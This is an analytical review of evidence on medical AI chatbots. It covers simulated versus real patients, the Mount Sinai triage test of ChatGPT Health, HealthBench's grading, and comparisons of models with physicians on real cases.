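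A more realistic alternative is to have another language model play the patient. Simulated patients are cheap and available in any number, and bad advice harms no one. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. Across 300 conversations, it talked to each of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

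The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. They also varied much less than real participants, who disagreed with one another even when given the same scenario and chatbot. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

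An overestimate would matter less if simulated patients struggled with the same scenarios as people, but there was no sign of this for naming conditions. For disposition, the relationship was weak. With GPT-4o, humans scored about 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not have used the simulation to find out which patients were at risk.

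Simulated users have also given misleading results outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they were rarely ambiguous and rarely expressed frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

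Designers can make simulated patients more difficult. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) gave some of them vague memories or made them disoriented. Two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and found that the patients behaved as intended and sounded plausible. However, a simulation may produce a success rate that is far too high even if every line its patients write is something a real patient could say. Only a comparison with real people's results can detect this.

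### Splitting the gap into parts

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate how much each problem contributed. Their starting point is that a benchmark score predicts performance in use only if certain assumptions hold, such as that patients describe their symptoms as fully as doctors do. Each assumption that fails adds a term, written Γ (the Greek letter gamma), and the terms add up to the benchmark–deployment gap:

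benchmark score − score in use = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

For naming conditions, the benchmark score is the 95% that the models achieved on the full scenarios. Raman and colleagues then dropped one assumption at a time:

1. They replaced the doctors' description with a single message in a patient's words. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83%, so Γ₁ is 12 points.
2. They moved from single messages to whole conversations. Accuracy fell to 64%, so Γ₂ is 19 points.
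3. They counted the participant's final answer instead of the chatbot's suggestions. Accuracy fell to 34%, so Γ₃ is 30 points.

The sum is 12 + 19 + 30 = 61 points, which is the whole distance from 95% to 34%.

Raman and colleagues call the first two "task" assumptions, because researchers can check them from conversations alone. A better benchmark, with patients' own messages and several turns of conversation, could account for both. They call the third an "outcome" assumption, because it depends on what people do with the advice, which no benchmark can measure. Even a very good benchmark would therefore miss about half of the gap. They recommend documenting such assumptions and testing them in stages.

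The second term is surprising, because a longer conversation gives the model more information and should help. One possible reason, based on the conversations that Bean and colleagues read, is that several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model that answers such a question may never list the other possibilities.

The size of each term depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, because the assumptions affect one another. Suppose they had first allowed a whole conversation while keeping the doctors' full description. The model would already have had every relevant fact, so the conversation might have lowered the score very little. Switching to patients' own messages would then have caused nearly the whole fall from 95% to 64%. The term for patients' wording would have been about 31 points instead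 of 12, making incomplete messages look like a much bigger problem even though the starting and final scores were the same.

The roughly equal split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on the order. Participants' final answers were right about 53% as often as the chatbots' suggestions (34 divided by 64). If people advised by a fully informed model had also kept only 53% of its correct suggestions, this would have cut accuracy from 95% to about 50%. The outcome term would then be about 45 points, and the task terms would share the remaining 16. The task assumptions' total stays the same only if both come before the outcome assumption, although Raman and colleagues write that it does so in any order.

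These figures are hypothetical, and real losses may not be proportional. Still, the term for people's own decisions is large in either order, so it is a good candidate for testing. Raman and colleagues intend the terms as a rough ranking of which assumptions to test first, and caution that the numbers may not carry over to other studies. The decomposition also covers only what participants wrote down. Because nobody in the experiment was ill, it has no term for whether a right answer leads to recovery.

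### Newer chatbots and real symptoms

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn one of them, GPT-4o. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company's current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions would address one of the main weaknesses in the Oxford conversations. Better medical knowledge alone would help less, since the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the facts.

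*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models ask questions before they give advice. In July 2026, the researchers gave four scripted cases to models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In each case, the patient opened with a vague message, such as blaming vomiting on food poisoning, and revealed the danger later. The models asked at least three questions relevant to the urgency of the case in 8 of the 12 first replies, but in 9 of the 12 they also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything.

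In the food poisoning case, the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, which can be fatal. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medication. A patient who read the advice about bland food and closed the chat might never have mentioned the insulin.

When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 replies. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. They ran each case once per model with and without the instruction, so the counts are rough. A script also cannot show what a real patient would have done. Still, the result suggests that developers could fix part of the problem without training a new model.

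Another objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the *New York Times* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A real patient can answer questions that the scenario didn't cover and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25. But pain and fear could make a real patient's account worse. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

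The control group could also search the web, so the experiment did not compare chatbots with having no help. A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise have guessed, yet be no better than the health service's website. For most people in Britain, though, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is searching the web. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* made a similar comparison in Australia, where researchers assigned people to Microsoft Copilot or Google to answer questions about using the health system. Copilot users did better on two of eight tasks, with no clear difference on the other six.

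People with some medical training can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits, and the Oxford participants lost most of the information at those two steps. The Oxford scenarios also described common conditions that people may already know, so a chatbot had less to add.

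*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the largest study with real symptoms, supports having the chatbot lead the conversation. In the study, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible causes, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. Two of the four asked questions that doctors learn to ask, and their lists of up to five conditions included the participant's reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did about as well, at 72.1%.

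These figures measure the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, not far below the *SymptomAI* results, but the users' own answers were right only about a third of the time. The two studies used different cases and scoring methods, but a good interview evidently doesn't guarantee that the patient will pick the right condition from the list. The *SymptomAI* accuracy figures also come only from people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, about 9% of the total. Participants could report one at the outset, so some may have already known their diagnosis when they described their symptoms.

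Other studies of real patients measure how people feel about the help. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 adults in the United States either an ordinary chatbot or one of two designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specialized chatbots more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. But participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before their appointment. Every group also had a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether using one is better than using none.

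*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a trial that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Those patients were less satisfied overall, found communication with the doctor less smooth and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. The comparison included everyone who had access, whether or not they used it, so differences in who chose to use the chatbot cannot explain the result. The result does not prove that the chatbot harmed anyone's health, because patients sometimes have good reason to question a doctor and may not act as they said they would.

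*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that evidence on chatbots for judging symptoms rested largely on what people intended to do rather than what they did. An exception for AI symptom checkers more broadly is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which looked at both the care people intended to seek and the care they received. According to Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, people in that study were less uncertain after using the tool and made more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers of this kind often ask a structured series of questions, so the patient does not have to know in advance which facts matter.

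## ChatGPT Health and the recognition of emergencies

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service made for the kind of question that the Oxford participants asked. It is a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that replies draw on their own history and test results. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI describes uses such as understanding lab results and preparing for appointments, and states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI also says that doctors' feedback shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", so advice about urgency was part of the design.

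Two days after the launch, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing that advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the product advised less urgent care than the patients needed in 52% of emergencies. This widely repeated figure is based on only two medical conditions.

At that point, OpenAI had opened the product only to a small group from a waiting list. Mount Sinai's press release about the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), attributes 40 million daily health users to the tool, but Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) reports that figure for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI has since made the health features widely available, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely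 available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

### HealthBench, the test behind the product

At the launch, OpenAI cited as evidence that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and that it had evaluated the model behind the product on HealthBench, a benchmark it built with those physicians.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians listed types of situation, and OpenAI generated the conversations from those lists, as Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in their replies to the journal's referees. Physicians also wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should include or subtracts points for something it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

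Suppose an answer to someone with chest pain can earn 10 points for sending them to hospital, 8 for explaining the possible causes and 7 for asking about other symptoms. An answer that does everything except send them to hospital scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. That failure would hardly show in an average over thousands of conversations. Emergencies are one of HealthBench's seven themes, so OpenAI could have reported a separate score for them, but its launch announcement gives no HealthBench score.

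GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. It scores 0.709 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that it couldn't do much better, since physicians disagree among themselves in about 22.5% of cases. However, OpenAI's physicians checked only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, about 85% of the criteria that applied were specific to a single conversation, and the agreement figure doesn't cover those.

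The choice of grader also affects the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemma 4 31B, which agreed with physicians almost as well on the shared criteria (0.698) but graded the specific ones more leniently. Its developers therefore did not compare their scores with published HealthBench results.

OpenAI thus built the test, the grader and the product. A developer that designs its own test decides which failures count and how heavily, and it can keep adjusting a model until the score rises. A high score shows that the model does what OpenAI and its physicians thought to ask for, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers they overlooked. OpenAI's multiple roles don't make the scores false, and few outside groups could recruit hundreds of physicians. OpenAI also released the benchmark, which allowed other researchers to find its weaknesses.

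### What the Mount Sinai researchers tested

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 vignettes based on 30 clinical situations from 21 areas of medicine. Each situation had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added lab results, vital signs and examination findings. They ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

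The prompt asked ChatGPT Health for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four levels of care. Three physicians had set the right level independently, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right level of care | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
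|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale and worst at both ends. Objective data raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of that gain came from minor problems, where the share of patients sent to a doctor unnecessarily fell from 95% to 34%. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's plan to connect medical records, although someone who falls ill at home will often have no recent results.

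ChatGPT Health's explanations were often better than its advice. In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old has wheezed for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have only partly helped. The fuller version adds low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together with the other readings suggest that the patient's breathing may soon fail. One reply described the attack as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

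The other missed emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In one reply, ChatGPT Health identified the condition but still advised a medical visit within two days. It evidently had the relevant medical information in these cases but still made the wrong decision. An exam question about the diagnosis alone would not have revealed the error.

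Users couldn't have relied on the confidence ratings to spot these errors. Ratings averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots likewise reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

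### How many emergencies lie behind the 52%

The 52% stands for 33 of 64 responses. The supplementary tables that Ramaswamy and colleagues published show which scenarios they came from, along with four emergencies that the researchers added later in January:

| Emergency | Under-triaged with objective data | Under-triaged with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
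| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The 64 responses aren't independent, because 16 prompts that describe the same attack in nearly the same words mostly produce the same answer. The margin of error is therefore wider than the roughly 12 percentage points either way that independent responses would give. One referee objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", and the researchers agreed.

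The rate depends far more on the choice of scenarios than on the number of responses. Any two of the six emergencies in the table would give a rate between 0% and 52%, with asthma and ketoacidosis giving the highest. All six together give 33 of 192, or 17%. That isn't an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies either, since the researchers added the last four because they were textbook cases. OpenAI may also have updated the model between the two rounds of testing.

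The data do support the narrower finding that, in January 2026, ChatGPT Health consistently gave this asthma patient less urgent advice than the guidelines called for, and sometimes did the same for a patient whose lab results showed ketoacidosis. The researchers think it recognises emergencies with classic signs but struggles when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. The two scenarios suggest this pattern but are too few to test it.

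### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis messages

In the study, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice would change were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The advice differed from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

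This effect appeared only in the vignettes for which the physicians accepted two levels of care. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lower acceptable level. In the vignettes with one right answer, the remark had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly less common with it (13.4%) than without it (17.9%). A relative's reassurance therefore made advice less stable in borderline cases, but the study doesn't show that it could stop the product from recognising an emergency.

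Race and gender had no significant effect either, though the estimate for race was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recorded whether a banner with the number of a US suicide crisis line appeared when a user described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no lab results, but in none of the 16 when the message included normal results. They then tested seven scenarios with and without normal lab results, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four of these, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

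In Mount Sinai's press release, Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support the weaker claim that the alerts had no systematic relationship with severity, as the researchers acknowledged in their replies to the referees. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had a method in mind, 23 of 96 (24%) when the person had active suicidal thoughts without a method, and 2 of 32 (6%) when the thoughts were passive. All 23 in the middle group came from a single scenario. Unpredictable alerts are still a serious problem, because a person in danger may get no prompt to call for help.

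### OpenAI's response and a retest of the method

OpenAI welcomed independent research, but a spokesperson told Pulse Today, a news site for doctors, that the company continuously updates the model and that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The referees had raised a similar concern. Real users write loosely and can answer follow-up questions, whereas the study's prompts were orderly and told the model to pick a lettered answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

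Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that complete, clear information makes the test easier than real life, so the true error rate is probably higher. That is plausible for users who leave out important symptoms, as many did in the Oxford study. But a chatbot might also do better when it can ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the 60 vignettes, in their basic form, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they were retesting the method and not the product. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both:

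| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the third. The difference comes largely from how the researchers scored free-text answers. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no lab results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no level for same-day care, and two AI judges, told to score only the main recommendation, often recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48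 hours. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency room every time.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation fixes the models' poor triage. They withdrew that claim after this larger test, in which triage was slightly worse with free text. Their design still cannot distinguish a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because each format produced a new response. The patient also had no chance to reply, although 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model didn't yet have.

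The most consistent failure in the study was the asthma case, which the six models under-triaged in most of their responses in every answer format when given only the symptoms. But doctors also disagreed about whether this patient had to go to the emergency room. Three physicians working from guidelines had decided that the patient did, while the physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not share that view.

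*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) states that GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians compared its answers with answers other physicians had written without AI, and judged that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran these tests itself and gives no results on the Mount Sinai vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the vignettes public, so anyone with access could rerun them, though newer models may by now have been trained on them.

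### Potential harm on real consultations

A test with two main emergencies cannot show how models compare on safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes a potentially severe error if it leaves out an action that all the raters consider essential or recommends one that they all consider severely harmful.

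One patient had advanced melanoma and had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent a reaction.

In the latest version of the study, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have led to such an error in 37% of cases, more than any model did. For a patient who can't get a specialist's opinion, even a flawed model may therefore be better than no advice. The Mount Sinai test included no comparison with doing nothing, so it can't show whether its imaginary patients would have done better without ChatGPT Health.

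More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to send someone to hospital. A user is unlikely to notice such an error because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The scoring may inflate this share somewhat, because the AI grader can count an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and longer answers covered more of the essential actions. The rates reflect the panel's judgment of potential harm, since no patient received the advice.

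Ordinary benchmarks predicted these errors well only when the comparison included weak models. An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues compared severe error rates with scores on other medical and general benchmarks, but the latest version omits this analysis. The typical benchmark accounted for 53% of the variation in severe error rates across all models and 9% among the better half. Part of this drop is statistical, because a difference of two percentage points between strong models is only two cases out of 100. Still, as with the law exams in *LegalScope*, the scores are little help in choosing among the leading models.

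Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases, some with AI and some without. The doctors' plans scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4, but still well below those of the leading models working alone. Those who used it sent fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out essential advice the model had given them.

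## Models compared with physicians on real patient cases

In 2024, Hager and colleagues found that language models that did well on medical exams were less accurate when they had to work from hospital records. Exam questions, unlike hospital records, give the relevant facts in order, so doctors had good reason to distrust exam scores. Later evidence is much more favorable to the models. The best of it comes from six experiments that *Science* published in April 2026, in which a reasoning model matched or outscored physicians. One of the experiments used the records of real emergency patients.

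### Five experiments on written cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave five sets of written cases to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and compared its answers with those of physicians. The table refers to attending physicians, who are fully trained, and residents, who are still in training.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
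|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis listed in 78.3% | Less accurate on the 101 cases with a physician baseline |
| Write up the reasoning behind a diagnosis | 20, each in four stages | Full marks on 78 of 80 | Full marks on 28 of 80 (attending) and 16 of 72 (residents) |
| Decide how to manage a patient | 5 | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with access to GPT-4 |
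| Diagnose unpublished cases | 6 | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with access to GPT-4 |
| Estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |

The published cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and developers of diagnostic software have tested their programs on them since the 1950s. o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of the cases. Researchers asked it which test to order next in 136 cases, and it chose correctly in 87.5% of those.

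The model may have read these cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. But those percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. The six unpublished cases are a better test, and o1-preview did very well on them, but with so few cases its lead over the unaided doctors was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

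o1-preview had no clear advantage on the measure closest to patient safety. For 18 of the write-up cases, physicians had listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's first list of diagnoses included a median of 92% of these, which was not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents.

Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 41% on the management cases, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes this and suggests that doctors may defer to the model without realising it. On the unpublished cases, though, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and doctors who could consult it scored only two points higher than doctors who couldn't. Doctors with access would have scored much higher if they had been deferring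 to the model on those cases.

### Long lists and old comparisons

The most quoted result is the model's score of 89% on the management cases, against 34% for physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* reproduces a letter to *Science* in which critics object that the marking scheme mostly adds points for sensible items and doesn't subtract any for bad ones. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items, and a CT scan of the abdomen earns the same one point as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. A model that lists everything will collect points that a doctor misses by writing down only what she would do.

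The critics found a similar problem in the test plans for the published cases. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, but the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

They are right about the marking scheme, but it can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, yet it scored only 42% under the same scheme. o1-preview also beat the doctors on the published cases when only the first diagnosis counted, so that a long list would not help.

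In their letter, the critics also object that the physicians' scores in all five experiments came from earlier publications. Brodeur and colleagues reused the same cases, so the critics are wrong to say that those physicians had worked on different ones. Their point about graders is stronger, because the model's lead would look bigger than it was if the new graders were more generous than the old ones.

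### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

The sixth experiment avoids both problems because o1 and the physicians worked from the same records and had the same graders. The records came from 76 randomly selected patients who were admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center through its emergency department.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper. They took text from each patient's record at three points. The first batch, from triage, consisted mainly of a nurse's notes and vital signs. The second added the emergency doctor's notes, lab results and imaging reports, and the third contained the notes from admission to the ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five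 possible diagnoses.

Another language model then put all the lists into the same format, and two other physicians scored them from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. When asked whether a person or a machine had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
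|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its leads had shrunk to 2 and 9 patients, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Many headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Panthagani (2026), in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, objects that neither of the two physicians was an emergency doctor. NPR corrected its headline. Panthagani, who works in emergency medicine, also argues that the test measured the wrong thing, because an emergency doctor's first task is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. Such a doctor might fill the list's five places with rare but deadly conditions and leave out a more likely but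 harmless one, which the graders would count as a miss. It would be more useful to measure how often each list left out a deadly condition.

The choice of patients also limits the result. Much of the purpose of triage is to distinguish patients who need admission from those who can safely go home. All 76 patients were admitted, so the experiment could not test whether o1 can make that distinction.

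It isn't clear why the model's lead shrank. The critics in *Science* think AI has an edge only when information is sparse. Panthagani notes that admission is where internists regularly work, so they should be at their best there. Another possible explanation is that the admission notes include the admitting doctors' assessment of the patient, so by then the model and the physicians could all read what other doctors had concluded. Even the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis.

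Brodeur and colleagues concede several of these points. In *Science* they call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about urgency and immediate treatment than diagnosis. The earlier version claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment, but the published paper drops the word. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Narang (2026) interviewed Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors. Rodman said the paper's basic claim is that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data. He added that this doesn't mean deploying them would improve care. In his view, the models are very good at putting together information that a physician has already gathered.

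The emergency results support that narrower claim. They are also the best evidence so far that high exam scores reflect a real ability, because no examiner wrote the cases and the model had to use the notes as they were written.

### How little of a case a model needs

Several of the same researchers have since tested whether a model can diagnose published cases from their opening words alone. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained an automated grader, PrecepTron, to score answers as physicians do. They then gave GPT-5 the opening words of 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all published after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 saw roughly 40 words or fewer of each case, compared with about 1,080 in a full presentation. It listed ten diagnoses per case, and the list included the right one in 42% of cases.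 Its first choice was right in only 12%.

Memorization can't explain this result, because the cases were new. A model that knows which diseases tend to follow a given case opening can presumably fill a list of ten with good guesses, and a lenient scoring rule gives it full credit. The gap between 42% and 12% shows how much of the credit came from the length of the list.

The management cases fared worse. On four of the five questions that Buckley and colleagues used, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points from the first 50 tokens of text (about 40 words), and on three of them it needed only the first 10. The researchers suggest that the questions revealed clinical details and that the marking scheme may reward good guesses. Either way, o1-preview's 89% is weak evidence of how well it understood the particular patient, and this supports the letter to *Science* more strongly than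 anything in the letter itself.

This criticism applies less to the emergency experiment, because each list was limited to five diagnoses. But when Buckley and colleagues had PrecepTron regrade those lists, they described o1 as performing on par with the physicians at each stage, a weaker result than the one in *Science*.

A model's ability to answer from partial information can be dangerous when a patient has left something out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when they had a complete history, and in only 13.8% when they had a fifth of the information.

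Models still tend to do worse on real cases than on tidy ones, as Hager and colleagues found in 2024. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares ten systems on standardised and real-world scenarios, and eight of them scored lower on the real ones. The real scenarios may simply be harder, for doctors as well. The rankings also changed, with Qwen3.8-Max falling from third to ninth and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro from second to seventh. Since 2024, however, at least one model given real records has performed comparably to physicians who read the same records.

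### General models against specialised clinical tools

Doctors can get AI advice from general chatbots or from tools made for them, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which base their answers on medical literature. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Three general models outscored both specialised tools on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark.

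According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the first version of the study used an OpenAI model as the only grader on OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. One reviewer called this circular and objected that both benchmarks were public, so the newest models might have trained on them. The NYU researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models and, more usefully, added 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care.

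Twelve physicians rated the answers to these questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general models higher. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, but OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity, so part of the general models' lead came from presentation.

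*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies protested. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged that the NYU team had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the team had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the results, since the researchers released only some of the 100 questions.

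OpenEvidence also argued, in a critique quoted in *Benchmark bickering*, that general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench largely rewards style. Those complaints are fair for the first 1,000 items, but they don't apply to the clinicians' own questions, which had never been public. The problem with those questions is that they came from clinicians using a GPT product, who may bring it the kind of question it answers well.

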